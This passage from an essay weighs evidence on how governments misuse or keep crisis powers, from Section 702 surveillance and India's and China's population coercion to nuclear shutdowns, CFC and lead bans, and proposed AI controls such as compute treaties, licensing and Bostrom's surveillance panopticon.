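Higgs considered authority more important than spending, and authority can persist without any spending. Congress passed the Trading with the Enemy Act in 1917 to control commerce with Germany and its allies. In 1933 President Franklin Roosevelt cited it to close every bank in the United States in response to a banking panic unrelated to the war.

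Higgs also described a crisis with no ratchet. During the depression of the 1890s, President Grover Cleveland's administration resisted demands for intervention, and Higgs attributed its resistance to the ideology of the time. The hypothesis also does not easily explain Sweden, which stayed out of both world wars and still developed one of the largest governments in the democratic world. Crises are therefore only one cause of government growth, and a government that is larger after a war might have grown anyway.

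Many crisis powers have ended. The US government took over the railways in December 1917 and returned them to their owners in March 1920. It dropped most of its Second World War price controls in 1946. Britain introduced identity cards in 1939, and the police were still demanding them in 1950, when a motorist named Clarence Willcock refused to show his. The High Court upheld Willcock's conviction but criticised the police for using a wartime law in routine work, and the government abolished the cards in 1952.

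Most pandemic powers ended too. *Democratic health in the corona pandemic* reports that governments postponed 80 elections between February 2020 and February 2022, but held about twice as many on schedule. Postponement was the norm in April 2020 but became steadily rarer. In the first eight months of 2020, no democracy postponed an election without agreeing on a new date.

President Jimmy Carter declared a national emergency over the Iran hostage crisis in 1979, and presidents were still renewing it more than forty years after the hostages came home. Temple University's *Permanent Emergency* attributes such cases to poor design, because constitutions cover how emergencies begin in much more detail than how they end.

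In these examples, most of the powers that ended had imposed a daily burden on many voters or on an organised industry. The Iranian emergency, which is mainly a legal basis for sanctions, inconveniences few Americans. This pattern fits Stigler's point that people rarely organise against a burden they hardly notice, though a handful of examples cannot establish a rule.

### Section 702: how the power works

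Surveillance is a harm that few people notice. Section 702 of the US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act grew out of a secret warrantless surveillance programme that President George W. Bush began after the attacks of September 11, 2001. Congress enacted the section in 2008. Auditors and judges have reviewed its use ever since, creating an unusually detailed record of how officials used a preventive power.

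Section 702 lets the government make US communications companies hand over the messages of foreigners abroad who are likely to have foreign intelligence. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which works in secret, approves the government's procedures once a year rather than issuing an order for each target. The government had 349,823 targets in 2025, according to the *Annual Statistical Transparency Report* (2026) from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence.

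Officials may not target Americans, but they collect messages between Americans and targets. The Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) receives a small part of this material and can search it for an American's name, phone number or email address without a warrant. Each search must be intended to find foreign intelligence, tailored to that purpose, and based on specific facts suggesting it will succeed.

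### How the searches went wrong

The fullest account of the FBI's searches is *A Review of the Federal Bureau of Investigation's Querying Practices* (2025), by the Justice Department's Office of the Inspector General. For the first several years, the department's audits found no significant problems, and Congress renewed the law in 2012 without substantive change. From about 2016, auditors found more and more improper searches, so judging the power by its early record would have been too optimistic.

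Some agents misunderstood the legal standard. They also ran "batch jobs", which searched for many names at once on a single justification, so one bad decision could produce thousands of improper searches. In 2018 the surveillance court ruled that the FBI's procedures, as agents applied them, violated both the law and the US Constitution's protection against unreasonable searches.

The FBI responded with new training and a requirement to justify searches for Americans in writing, but serious violations continued in 2020 and 2021. Agents improperly searched for people arrested during the summer 2020 protests, suspects in the January 2021 attack on the US Capitol, members of Congress, and more than 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign.

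The design of the software caused many other violations. Until 2021, the FBI's systems included Section 702 material in every search unless the agent opted out, and some agents did not know they were searching it. The FBI had chosen this setting to reduce the chance of missing a threat, even though it increased the risk of false alarms.

Most of this looks like error rather than deliberate abuse. But protesters, donors and legislators are the people critics of surveillance worry about, and an agent who misunderstands the rules still invades their privacy.

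The official counts measure different things. In 2021 the department's auditors found more than 60,000 mislabelled searches. In over 90% of these, agents had failed to mark details as belonging to an American, which could deprive that person of legal protections. The FBI's own auditors checked a sample of 2,159 searches from April 2020 to March 2021 and found that 82% met the legal standard. In a second sample of 558 searches from July 2021 to March 2022, 96% met it. Both samples included some material collected under other surveillance powers.

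### What the reforms changed

Between the two audits, the FBI stopped including Section 702 material in searches by default and began requiring a lawyer to approve large batches of searches. In 2022 it began requiring senior officials to approve searches involving politicians or journalists, and in 2023 it added escalating penalties for agents who repeatedly broke the rules. Congress wrote many of these measures into law in April 2024. Congress also required a supervisor or lawyer to approve almost every search for an American, told the Justice Department to audit all such searches, and banned most searches meant only to find evidence of a crime.

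The FBI ran 119,383 searches for Americans in 2022, 57,094 in 2023, 5,518 in 2024 and 7,413 in 2025, according to the official summary *FISA Section 702 By The Numbers*. These totals include both proper and improper searches. The DOJ Office of the Inspector General concluded that widespread improper searching appeared to have stopped and that most remaining violations were administrative mistakes such as typing errors.

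The problem may not be over. The review covered only one year under the new law and relied on the department's auditors to decide which searches were improper. It also found that a filtering tool in the FBI's main system had generated searches that the FBI did not track, so the official totals may be too low. In March 2026 the surveillance court reportedly objected to filters that let analysts extract Americans' messages without the required approvals or records. The ruling remains secret, and this account comes from *Senators* (2026), a summary by the website VPNLab.io of reporting in *WIRED*.

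The safeguards can also weaken. The FBI's internal audit office has never been fully staffed, and in 2025 the FBI decided to abolish the office director's post and move the office into another division. The legal requirement to audit every search for information about an American was set to expire in April 2026.

The reforms may also have made agents too cautious. Several officials told the Inspector General's staff that agents might now be avoiding searches they ought to run, and so missing threats. Nobody has measured how often this happens. But agents may stop making proper searches if their agency punishes improper ones heavily enough, so officials do not always prefer false alarms to misses.

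The power began as a response to terrorism, but its purpose has widened. The 2024 law expanded the definition of foreign intelligence to include international drug trafficking, and in April 2025 the court approved surveillance for that purpose. Congress made this change openly, so it was not abuse.

### Where the law stands in late 2026

The 2024 law renewed Section 702 for only two years. *Keep Pushing* (Guariglia, 2026), published by the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, reports that when the two years ran out, legislators from both parties insisted on a warrant requirement, and Congress agreed to extend the law by just ten days. Attempts to pass another temporary extension failed in June, according to ABC News' *A key US government surveillance program is set to expire* (2026). By then, many Democrats had turned against renewal because President Trump had picked Bill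 Pulte, a loyalist who worked in mortgage regulation, to lead the intelligence agencies.

An expiry date in a law (a sunset clause) does not always end the power on that date. Section 702 expired in June 2026, but the surveillance continued. The court had approved another year of it in March, so agencies can keep collecting until March 17, 2027 (Sledge 2026, *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*).

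Supporters want to renew Section 702, which allows warrantless surveillance, before the new Congress meets in January. *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* (Baratta, 2026) reports that Republican senator Mike Rounds has described a plan to attach the renewal to the annual defence bill. Jim Himes, the Democrat in line to chair the House Intelligence Committee, also wants to act now because he expects the next Congress to pass "a very different 702".

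Congress is deciding without a public version of the court's latest ruling. The government had to release it by September 13, and the Electronic Privacy Information Center sued for it on November 24 (Rijo, 2026, *US surveillance ruling 72 days overdue for release, privacy group EPIC sues*). One senator says the court "found major compliance problems".

### What the base rates are

Forecasters often start from a base rate, which is how often something happens in a class of similar cases. The base rate of misuse depends on what one counts. The FBI's two audits found misuse in 18% and then 4% of searches. About 13% of emergency declarations involved misuse, and about 30% of governments committed major violations during the pandemic. Averaging these figures would be meaningless because they measure different things.

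Even a low rate of abuse can also make some abuse nearly certain when a power is used often. If 4% of searches are improper, independently of one another, the chance of at least one improper search in a hundred is about 98%. Anyone who proposes a power that officials will use often should therefore assume some misuse, and ask how much harm it would do and how quickly someone would notice.

Serious misuse is less common and happens more often in autocracies. None of these studies estimates the chance of a permanent tyranny. A few decades of data could not show whether a tyranny was permanent, and in most of the cases researchers counted, the country either stayed a democracy or was not one to begin with.

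The evidence on how often governments keep crisis powers is weaker. Higgs and others have compiled histories of powers that lasted, but estimating how often this happens would require a complete list of crisis powers and a count of how many ended. Historians are more likely to write about powers that survived, because there is less to explain about those that lapsed.

Recorded rates of abuse also depend on how closely anyone checks for it. The FBI's misuse of Section 702 is well known because auditors and a court were looking for it. A power that nobody audits will have fewer recorded abuses, even if officials misuse it just as often.

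### Powers over a technology

These rates come mostly from powers over people, so they may overstate the risk that governments would abuse or keep powers over AI. Emergency powers can let officials detain opponents, ban meetings and censor newspapers, which helps any government that wants to stay in office. A power to inspect data centres or forbid the release of an unsafe AI model is less directly useful for repression. It also applies to a small number of rich companies, which can fight back in court more easily than a detained protester can.

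However, Section 702 is formally a power over technology companies. It requires them to hand over data, and the harm falls on the people whose messages they carry. A power over AI companies could harm users in the same way if it let officials see what users write to AI systems or control the answers they get. The risk of abuse therefore depends more on what officials can learn and control through a law than on whether it names companies or people.

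Powers over a dangerous technology may also last longer than wartime or pandemic powers. When a war ends or pandemic case numbers fall, the public can demand its freedoms back. The knowledge of how to build a technology does not disappear, so there may never be an obvious moment to give up the power to control it.

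## What happened when governments acted early against a predicted disaster?

Governments mostly use emergency powers against dangers that have already arrived, and less often use coercion against a disaster that is only forecast. They did so on the largest scale in the 1970s and 1980s, when India and China, then home to more than a third of humanity, tried to prevent famine and lasting poverty by limiting births.

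### The forecast of famine

In 1968 Paul Ehrlich, an entomologist at Stanford University, published *The Population Bomb*, which warned that in the 1970s "hundreds of millions of people are going to starve to death". According to Smithsonian magazine's *The Book That Incited a Worldwide Fear of Overpopulation*, Ehrlich and his wife Anne drafted it in about three weeks from lecture notes. Ehrlich maintained that the book's famines were scenarios, not predictions, but in 1970 he told CBS News that "the end" would come within 15 years.

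Famines in the 1970s killed four to five million people, mostly because of war, but the world's death rate did not jump. Over the next fifty years, the share of people who were hungry fell from about one in four to about one in ten.

It is usually hard to tell a false alarm from a precaution that worked, but it is easier with the great famine that Ehrlich predicted. The world's population more than doubled, and most of the growth he feared went ahead, so birth control cannot be the main reason the famine never came. Farmers fed the extra people with better seeds, fertiliser and irrigation. Population Connection's *The response to Paul Ehrlich's death*, a sympathetic account, concedes that Ehrlich did not foresee how well these methods would work. Ehrlich considered the fall in hunger a temporary reprieve.

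The forecast changed policy long before anyone could check it. The World Bank, the United Nations Population Fund and private groups funded programmes to reduce births in poor countries, and several of these programmes paid health workers according to how many intrauterine devices (IUDs) they inserted. Dorling (2026), in *Paul R. Ehrlich obituary*, credits Ehrlich's book with helping to spread access to contraception and abortion, but also says it encouraged coercion in India and China.

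### India, 1975–77

India began a family planning programme in the early 1950s. From the mid-1960s the central government gave each state a target and paid people who agreed to sterilisation. Mass coercion began under the state of emergency that Prime Minister Indira Gandhi declared in June 1975, soon after a court found her guilty of electoral malpractice. Her government jailed opponents and censored the press, so few people could object to the coercion. Her son Sanjay, who held no office, pressed state leaders for more sterilisations.

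The *Population Policy Statement* that health minister Karan Singh issued in April 1976 accepted that poverty was the real enemy. But it argued that waiting for education and economic growth to lower the birth rate "is not a practical solution", because population growth was itself holding back the economy. It aimed to cut the birth rate, which Singh put at 35 per thousand people, to 25. Singh declined to make sterilisation compulsory nationwide, "at least for the time being", because, he said, many areas lacked the clinics and staff, but states could pass their own laws requiring it.

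*Data on Sterilization* (2025), from India's Ministry of Home Affairs, gives the numbers that Justice J. C. Shah's commission of inquiry collected after the emergency.

| Area and year | Target | Sterilisations |
|---|---|---|
| India, 1975–76 | 2,485,000 | 2,624,755 |
| India, 1976–77 | 4,255,500 | 8,132,209 |
| Delhi, 1976–77 | 29,000 | 138,517 |
| Madhya Pradesh, 1976–77 | 267,500 | 1,001,000 |
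| Kerala, 1976–77 | 222,500 | 206,600 |

In September 1976, doctors sterilised 1.7 million people, as many as in an average year of the previous decade, according to The Luminary, a Lancaster University postgraduate magazine. The totals do not separate forced operations from voluntary ones, so they do not show how many of the eight million were forced.

India carried out nearly twice as many sterilisations as its national target, without a national law, by putting pressure on public employees. *When Sterilizations Lower Immunizations* (Pelras and Renk, 2022) describes how teachers, tax collectors and police officers could receive quotas of people to bring in, often weekly, and could lose pay or their jobs if they fell short. Many also had to be sterilised themselves to keep their benefits. These quotas are an example of Wolf's internalities, because they rewarded operations whether or not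 they prevented births. An official got the same credit for a man who wanted no more children as for one who could have had several. The Shah Commission received 548 complaints about the sterilisation of unmarried people and reports of 1,774 deaths, or about one death for every 6,000 operations over the two years.

The campaign also shifted risk onto children. Pelras and Renk measured each state's excess sterilisations, meaning those beyond the number the central government had considered achievable. They compared children born after the emergency with their older siblings and with older children in the same village. If half of a state's sterilisations were excess, a child born afterwards was 34% less likely to receive the triple vaccine against diphtheria, whooping cough and tetanus than if none were. Nationally, that would mean about six million fewer vaccinated children. Pelras and Renk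 think the most likely cause is that parents stopped trusting government health workers. They found less support for other explanations, such as a cut in health services.

The drive stopped almost as suddenly as it had started. Gandhi called an election in January 1977 and lost it in March, and voters in the states with the most coercion were more likely to vote against her party. *India's Population Policy*, a World Bank staff paper, called the emergency a major setback for family planning itself.

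### Song Jian's projections

China's policy began with a more technical forecast by Song Jian, a missile scientist who specialised in cybernetics, the study of control systems. Song came to shape the family lives of a billion people partly because he had few rivals. Mao Zedong's government had all but destroyed Chinese demography and sociology, while most defence scientists kept working, as the anthropologist Susan Greenhalgh explains in UC Irvine's *Of Population Projections and Projectiles* (2010). Song also had computers and a powerful patron, Mao's science adviser Qian Xuesen.

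Greenhalgh's *Missile Science, Population Science* (2005) describes how Song adapted the work of the Club of Rome, whose 1972 report *The Limits to Growth* had used computer models to warn of global collapse. Between 1978 and 1980, Song used this work to persuade China's leaders that one child per couple was the only solution. In *Science, Modernity, and the Making of China's One‐Child Policy* (2003), Greenhalgh rejects the common view that the policy was simply the product of a repressive communist regime, because its core ideas came from Western science.

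Song's most alarming projection was that China would have 4.3 billion people by 2080. Wang, Cai and colleagues (2018) point out in *Is Demography Just a Numerical Exercise?* that this assumed women would keep having three children each for a hundred years. The result depends heavily on that number. A population replaces itself at about 2.1 births per woman, so at three births each generation is about 1.43 times as large as the last. By a rough calculation, one billion people would become 4.2 billion after four generations, or roughly a century, but only two billion at 2.5 births per woman.

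The three-birth figure came from a 1975 survey. Better data later put fertility that year at about 3.6. Song and a co-author replied in a footnote that the difference had no effect on the projection, but in the rough calculation the difference would double the final population. By the end of the decade, actual fertility had dropped below three.

Scholars disagree about how much Song's numbers mattered. Greenhalgh argues that they broke a political deadlock. Whyte, Wang and Cai, in *Challenging Myths About China's One-Child Policy* (2015), stress that the leaders were already considering a one-child limit in 1978 because they wanted income per person to grow faster, and that the projections gave them a scientific-sounding reason for it. Both could be true, because leaders who wanted a stricter policy would have found it easier to adopt an extreme one once an eminent scientist had told them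 there was no alternative.

### Fertility was already falling

Chinese women averaged almost six children each in 1970 and 2.7 or 2.8 by the end of the decade. At least 70% of the decline between 1970 and the 2010s came before the one-child policy began in 1980.

From the early 1970s the Chinese government pressed couples to have fewer children through a campaign called "later, longer, fewer", which set minimum ages for marriage, required at least four years between births, and limited couples to two children in cities and three in the countryside. Local officials kept records of women's menstrual cycles, pressed women to abort unauthorised pregnancies, and threatened to deny registration to extra children, who would then have no ration coupons or schooling. Whyte and colleagues think this coercion was the main cause of the fall in fertility. Wang and colleagues give more weight to better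 health and female literacy, which had made people more willing to have fewer children.

The one-child policy was harsher and at first achieved less. In 1983 alone, China carried out 14.4 million abortions and 20.7 million sterilisations, yet fertility fluctuated for most of the decade. The government had partly undermined itself by dropping the late-marriage rules, apparently thinking that the age at which a woman had her only child no longer mattered. Couples then married about two years younger, which produced a surge of first births.

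### The case that the policy worked

In 2006 China's family planning commission announced that birth control had prevented 400 million births since 1970. Researchers had fitted a straight line to China's birth rates between 1950 and 1970, extended it to 1998, and counted the gap between projected and actual births as births prevented. The line projected 28 births per thousand people in 1998, but 16 countries that had begun with similar birth rates and had no compulsory programme averaged 22 by then. Officials later credited the whole 400 million to the one-child policy, although most of the fall in fertility came before it.

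The best defence of the number comes from outside the government. In *The Astonishing Population Averted by China's Birth Restrictions*, Goodkind (2017) estimated the effect of birth limits without judging whether they were right. He projected China's population as if it had set no limits since the early 1970s and its fertility had followed other countries' paths. China would have had 360 million more people in 2015 if it had followed Vietnam, which had a milder two-child policy, and 520 million more if it had followed the 16 countries the critics themselves used. On the second comparison, the one-child policy accounted for 400 million.

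Wang and colleagues replied that reproducing the one-child figure requires fertility to rise from 2.8 births to 4.6 in a single year. They prefer a comparison with Thailand, where fertility followed a very similar path after the mid-1980s without coercion. They also object that Goodkind compares the one-child policy with no birth control, when the realistic alternative in 1979 was to keep the two-child rules.

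Gietel-Basten, Han and Cheng (2019), in *Assessing the impact of the "one-child policy" in China*, compared China with a "synthetic China", a weighted blend of countries that matched it on fertility, income, schooling and other measures before each policy. They used a statistical method to choose the blend, to avoid hand-picking countries. They found that the 1970s campaign reduced fertility substantially and that the one-child policy added little.

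Goodkind (2019), in *Formal comment on "Assessing the impact of the 'one-child policy' in China"*, criticizes that result because three-quarters of the blend of countries used to judge the policy was South Korea, whose economy was then among the fastest-growing in the world. Taken literally, the method implies that the policy left China with 70 million more people. Goodkind argues that births would have rebounded after 1979 without tighter limits, because many couples had postponed children they wanted and the break-up of collective farms made the old rules harder to enforce. He now assumes a rebound to about four births per woman, but no other country offers a good test of that assumption, since none had forced fertility down so fast.

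The effect of the one-child policy could therefore be anywhere from nearly nothing to hundreds of millions of people. But none of these estimates supports the forecast that justified it. Even Goodkind's highest estimate gives China about 1.9 billion people in 2015 and somewhat over two billion in 2060, while under Song's assumptions it would have passed three billion by 2050. Milder rules might also have been enough. Goodkind cites a 1985 study in which John Bongaarts and Greenhalgh calculated that a two-child limit with late marriage and wide spacing could have met the official target of 1.2 billion people by 2000.

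Fewer births would not by themselves show that China's birth limits prevented the predicted harm. Defenders credit the policy with faster economic growth and lower carbon emissions. Critics answer that it left China with a rapidly ageing population and far more boys than girls. They also argue that South Korea, Taiwan and other neighbours reached very low fertility through economic growth and voluntary programmes.

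The policy also ran for 35 years, though its founders had described it as a 30-year measure. In 2004, a group that included almost all of China's leading demographers proposed phasing it out. The family planning commission refused to accept census results showing very low fertility and warned that births would rebound. It published the 400 million figure in 2006, when the commission's future was in doubt.

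### Closing nuclear plants

Governments can also do harm when the danger is real. An earthquake and tsunami wrecked Japan's Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in March 2011. Within 14 months every nuclear plant in the country had stopped running, and replacing their power with fossil fuels raised electricity prices by as much as 38% in some regions, according to the Washington Examiner's *Shutdown of nuclear after Fukushima caused more deaths than the accident itself* (2019).

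In *Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle*, Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi (2019) tested whether higher electricity prices caused deaths by leading people to heat their homes less. They compared regions with different price rises and looked for extra deaths in very cold weather. In 21 large cities with about 28% of Japan's population, they attributed about 1,280 deaths between 2011 and 2014 to the higher prices. They also count 1,232 deaths from the evacuation around the Fukushima plant and a projected 130 from radiation. If the rest of the country was affected as the cities were, the higher prices killed more people in those four years than the accident did.

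The comparison does not settle whether the shutdown was a mistake, because it leaves out the benefit of closing the other plants, which was a lower chance of another accident. About nine-tenths of the deaths attributed to the Fukushima accident came from the evacuation, which was itself a precaution. The abstract of the revised paper, *The Unintended Effects from Halting Nuclear Power Production*, keeps the finding about cold weather and drops the comparison with the accident.

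The German evidence comes closer to a full accounting. Germany had planned for years to leave nuclear power, and after Fukushima it sped up, closing more than half of its nuclear capacity by the end of 2017. Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha used hourly data on power plants and a machine-learning model to estimate which plants would have run if the reactors had stayed open. They found that coal plants and imports replaced most of the lost power. The published version, *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out* (2022), estimates the cost to society at €3 billion to €8 billion a year, mostly from deaths caused by air pollution. An earlier draft gave a higher figure, about $12 billion. The often-quoted figure of 1,100 extra deaths a year comes from that draft, as reported in the Washington Examiner's *German nuclear phaseout is causing 1,100 additional deaths a year*.

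Jarvis and colleagues conclude that policymakers would have to greatly overestimate the risk or cost of an accident to think the phase-out worthwhile. A rough calculation supports this conclusion. If a severe accident cost €1 trillion, closing about ten reactors would have to prevent one every 125 to 333 years to justify a cost of €3 billion to €8 billion a year. That is one accident per 1,250 to 3,330 reactor-years. The world has had two accidents of the highest severity, Chernobyl and Fukushima, in roughly 20,000 reactor-years, or about one per 10,000. Still, much of the harm came from Germany closing its nuclear plants before its coal plants. The reverse order would have avoided most of the extra pollution.

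### Drug approval after thalidomide

Thalidomide, which doctors prescribed from 1957 as a sedative and for morning sickness, caused severe birth defects in more than 10,000 babies, mostly in Europe. It never went on sale in the United States because Frances Kelsey of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), using a 1938 law, kept asking for better evidence that it was safe. Congress nevertheless responded to the scandal in 1962 by requiring companies to prove that new drugs were effective as well as safe.

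Sam Peltzman tried to measure the cost of that requirement in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973). He used data from before 1962 to estimate how the number of new drugs depended on market size, then predicted how many would have appeared under the old law. The actual number fell from more than 40 a year to about 16, and he used his model to attribute the drop to the new law. He also looked for a benefit, reasoning that if many of the older drugs had been useless, doctors should have learned this and stopped prescribing them. He found little sign that they had. He concluded that the law cost patients about as much as a 5–10% tax on prescription drugs.

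Both halves of the estimate have weaknesses. Peltzman relied on doctors to notice which drugs worked, but by 1984 an FDA review of drugs approved before 1962 had found 1,051 of 3,443 products ineffective. Innovation also slowed in countries without the American law. The economists Henry Grabowski, John Vernon and Lacy Glenn Thomas reported in 1978 that the number of new drugs per dollar of research fell about sixfold in the United States during the 1960s and about threefold in Britain. By that comparison, the law roughly halved the number of new drugs per dollar, and something else, such as a shortage of easy discoveries, caused the rest of the decline. Britain had also tightened its own rules after thalidomide, so the true effect of regulation could be larger. These criticisms weaken Peltzman's number more than his main point, which is that slower approval harms people nobody can identify.

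### Iraq, 2003

The most harmful of these false alarms may be the one that led to the invasion of Iraq in March 2003. The United States and its allies invaded mainly on the grounds that Saddam Hussein's government had chemical and biological weapons and was reviving its nuclear programme. UN inspectors had returned to Iraq in November 2002 and found no stockpiles, but they left days before the invasion. The Iraq Survey Group, which the United States set up to find the weapons, concluded in 2004 that Iraq had destroyed its chemical stockpile in 1991 and had not restarted its nuclear programme. Well over 100,000 civilians died in the violence that followed the invasion.

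The error came partly from an earlier one. After the Gulf War of 1991, inspectors discovered that Iraq's nuclear programme was much more advanced than Western intelligence agencies had believed, and analysts did not want to underestimate it again. Saddam's record of obstruction also made it easy to interpret missing evidence as concealment. Anyone enforcing a ban on AI would find it similarly difficult to prove that no hidden programme exists.

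### The ozone layer

Early action has also worked. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland predicted that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in refrigerators and spray cans, would drift into the upper atmosphere and destroy the ozone that blocks ultraviolet light. The United States banned most CFC sprays in 1978. British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in 1985. In September 1987, before scientists had agreed on what was causing the hole, governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which required rich countries to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the century.

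The first cuts were too small to solve the problem, but the treaty provided for regular scientific reviews, and governments used them to turn the cuts into a phase-out. The treaty also restricted trade with countries that had not joined, and from 1990 a fund paid poorer countries to switch to substitutes. Countries have now eliminated about 99% of the substances the treaty controls. UN-backed scientists expect ozone over Antarctica to return to its 1980 level around 2066.

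The danger from CFCs was real. Scientists have measured their decline in the air, and they understand the chemistry well enough to estimate what would have happened if governments had not acted. In 2009, Paul Newman and colleagues at NASA reported that if CFC use had kept growing by 3% a year, two-thirds of the ozone layer would have been gone by 2065, according to their simulation.

Even the successful phase-out of CFCs shifted some risk to the climate. Many manufacturers replaced CFCs with hydrofluorocarbons, which do not deplete the ozone layer but trap a great deal of heat, so governments agreed in 2016 to cut those too.

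### Leaded petrol

Governments acted far too late on lead. In 1923 American companies began selling petrol with tetraethyl lead, which stopped engines from knocking. In October 1924 five workers died of lead poisoning at a refinery in New Jersey. Public health experts warned at a federal conference the next year that exhaust fumes would slowly poison the public, but an official committee found no good grounds for a ban and recommended further study. For the next four decades, the lead industry funded and controlled most of that research, and the scientists it paid argued that restrictions should wait for proof of harm.

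The United States began reducing lead in petrol in the 1970s and banned it in cars in 1996. Between 1976 and 1980, as refiners used less lead, the average level in Americans' blood fell by 37%. Algeria became the last country to stop selling leaded petrol for cars, in 2021. Michael McFarland, Matt Hauer and Aaron Reuben estimated in 2022 that more than 170 million living Americans had been exposed to harmful levels of lead as young children, and that lead had lowered IQ by an average of 2.6 points across the whole population. A regulator who had insisted on caution in 1925 would have prevented most of that harm, and would probably have been accused of holding back the car industry over a hypothetical risk.

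### What separates the good cases from the bad

These cases are hand-picked, so they cannot show how often early action succeeds. Nobody has a complete list of the predicted disasters that governments acted on, and people remember the extremes. Patterns are also easy to find once the results are known. Four differences still stand out.

One difference between these cases is whom the government coerced. The Montreal Protocol and the bans on leaded petrol mainly restricted companies, which lost some money and could adapt. Under population control, local officials with quotas to fill forced tens of millions of people into decisions about their own bodies, so an error in the forecast did far more damage. But leaving individuals alone doesn't guarantee a good result. The nuclear shutdowns coerced hardly anyone, yet they led to deaths from cold and air pollution.

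Feedback helped when it measured the harm itself and came from people with no stake in the result. In 2018 independent scientists noticed that emissions of one banned CFC were rising. They traced much of the increase to eastern China, and saw emissions fall after the government cracked down. India's population program counted sterilizations rather than the harm it was meant to prevent. In China, local officials could lose their posts for missing birth targets, which gave them a reason to hide births. Weapons inspectors in Iraq provided good feedback, but the governments planning the invasion did not wait for it.

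Cheap substitutes made the bans on CFCs and lead affordable, whereas Germany's main substitute for nuclear power was coal. A government cannot always tell in advance whether a cheap substitute will emerge. In 1987, chemical companies had no good replacement for many uses of CFCs, and the treaty gave them a reason to develop one.

Some mistakes are easier to reverse than others. Japan has restarted some of its reactors, while Germany is dismantling its own. India's voters could remove the government that ran the sterilisation drive, but they could not undo most of the operations. China raised its limit to three children in 2021, but fertility has stayed far below replacement. The harm from waiting can be just as hard to reverse. CFCs released before the treaty will remain in the air for decades, and removing lead from petrol did not undo the harm to children who had already breathed it.

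## What dangers could strong measures against AI risk create?

The risk of abuse depends on what officials can learn and control, so some proposals for governing AI are much more dangerous than others. The mildest would need little more than a register of large data centres, while the most extreme proposal for controlling dangerous technology in general would have everyone wear a camera.

### Preventive policing

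That idea comes from *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, in which Bostrom (2019) compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. A black ball is a technology that would devastate civilisation by default and that nobody can uninvent. One imaginary example is "easy nukes", nuclear bombs that anyone could make from glass, metal and a battery. Bostrom thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million, or over 8,000 people worldwide, would use such a weapon whatever the penalty.

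Bostrom finds most remedies too weak for this case. Other people could rediscover a secret recipe, and a material as common as glass can't be banned. Even halving the number of would-be destroyers might cut the risk by only 5% or 10%, because the remaining half could easily be enough to cause the destruction. States would therefore have to catch every plotter in advance. In Bostrom's sketch of a "High-tech Panopticon", everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones. Software scans the recordings and alerts officers, who can question the wearer or send a drone. At $140 per person per year, the system would cost less than 1% of world output. It would have to cover every country, because a state that refused, even to protect a constitutional right to privacy, could shelter someone who starts a deadly pandemic.

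Even very accurate software would mostly flag innocent people. If it wrongly flagged one innocent person in a thousand, officers would have to investigate 8 million innocent people to find 8,000 plotters. If it also missed 1% of the plotters, 80 would remain free to destroy a city.

Bostrom considers building a mass surveillance system early and leaving it on standby, because a state could not build one in the few days between the discovery of a dangerous technology and the first attack. He admits that this would create a risk of "turnkey totalitarianism", but suggests that the system could require permission from several independent bodies before it runs. He also thinks a system designed in calm times might be safer than one a frightened government builds in a crisis.

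Bostrom does not say whether the protection would be worth the danger. *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, criticises his plan as a universal antidote, but a reader pointed out in reply that Bostrom does discuss the downsides. Bostrom's case for surveillance depends on how likely it is that a black ball exists. AI could be one, for instance if anyone could download a model that designs plagues.

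### Treaties and bans

Controls on AI hardware could be much narrower, because training the most capable models takes thousands of specialised chips. In November 2025, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit, published a draft treaty called *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Under the draft, a coalition led by the United States and China would forbid anyone to train a model using more than 10^24 arithmetic operations. That is more than GPT-3 took in 2020 but less than outside estimates for GPT-4 in 2023. Anyone with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips would have to keep it in a facility that inspectors can monitor. By a rough calculation, 16 of these chips would need about five years to reach the cap.

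The draft would also ban some research, including work on more efficient training methods, because these would make the cap less effective. If efficiency doubled every year, a training run that needs 10^25 operations today would need only 10^24 in a little over three years. The authority would then have to lower the cap and watch smaller clusters of chips. A treaty that began with large data centres could end up covering ordinary businesses and universities. To enforce the research ban, officials would also have to find out what scientists are working on.

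AI chips have thousands of legitimate uses, so inspectors enforcing such controls have to learn something about what the chips are computing to tell a forbidden training run from a weather forecast. Supporters of the controls often compare the chips to uranium, but inspectors can check that a power station uses its uranium only to make electricity without knowing what anyone does with the electricity.

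Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in the US Congress in September 2026. It would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with listed "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development, and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. It has not become law. The ban's effects would depend heavily on the list of precursors, because regulators would have to act on signs of superintelligence before it exists. *Reason*, a libertarian magazine, objected in November that the ban would criminalise AI that people already use.

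### One project or a few licensed firms

A government could instead control who builds advanced AI. In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project, with the aim of developing advanced AI before China does. Others favour a single project for safety, because a developer with no rivals could slow down without being overtaken. To keep it the only project, a government would need the power to absorb or close the others.

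Licensing is a milder measure, which Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, proposed to the US Senate in May 2023. An agency would test the most capable models and could refuse or withdraw permission to build or release them. In *Ways I Expect AI Regulation To Increase Extinction Risk* (2023), the pseudonymous blogger 1a3orn imagines Congress requiring a licence for any model that takes more than a set amount of computing power, which outlaws the useful models that people could once download and run themselves. In this scenario, everyone then has to buy AI from a few licensed companies, which grow until three of them make more than half of everything manufactured in the United States.

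Both approaches would leave fewer organisations with the best AI. Windows on Theory's *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (July 2026) describes a conflict between controlling AI to prevent misuse and distributing it to prevent concentration of power, and favours narrow restrictions aimed at measurable risks.

### Monitoring turned on the public

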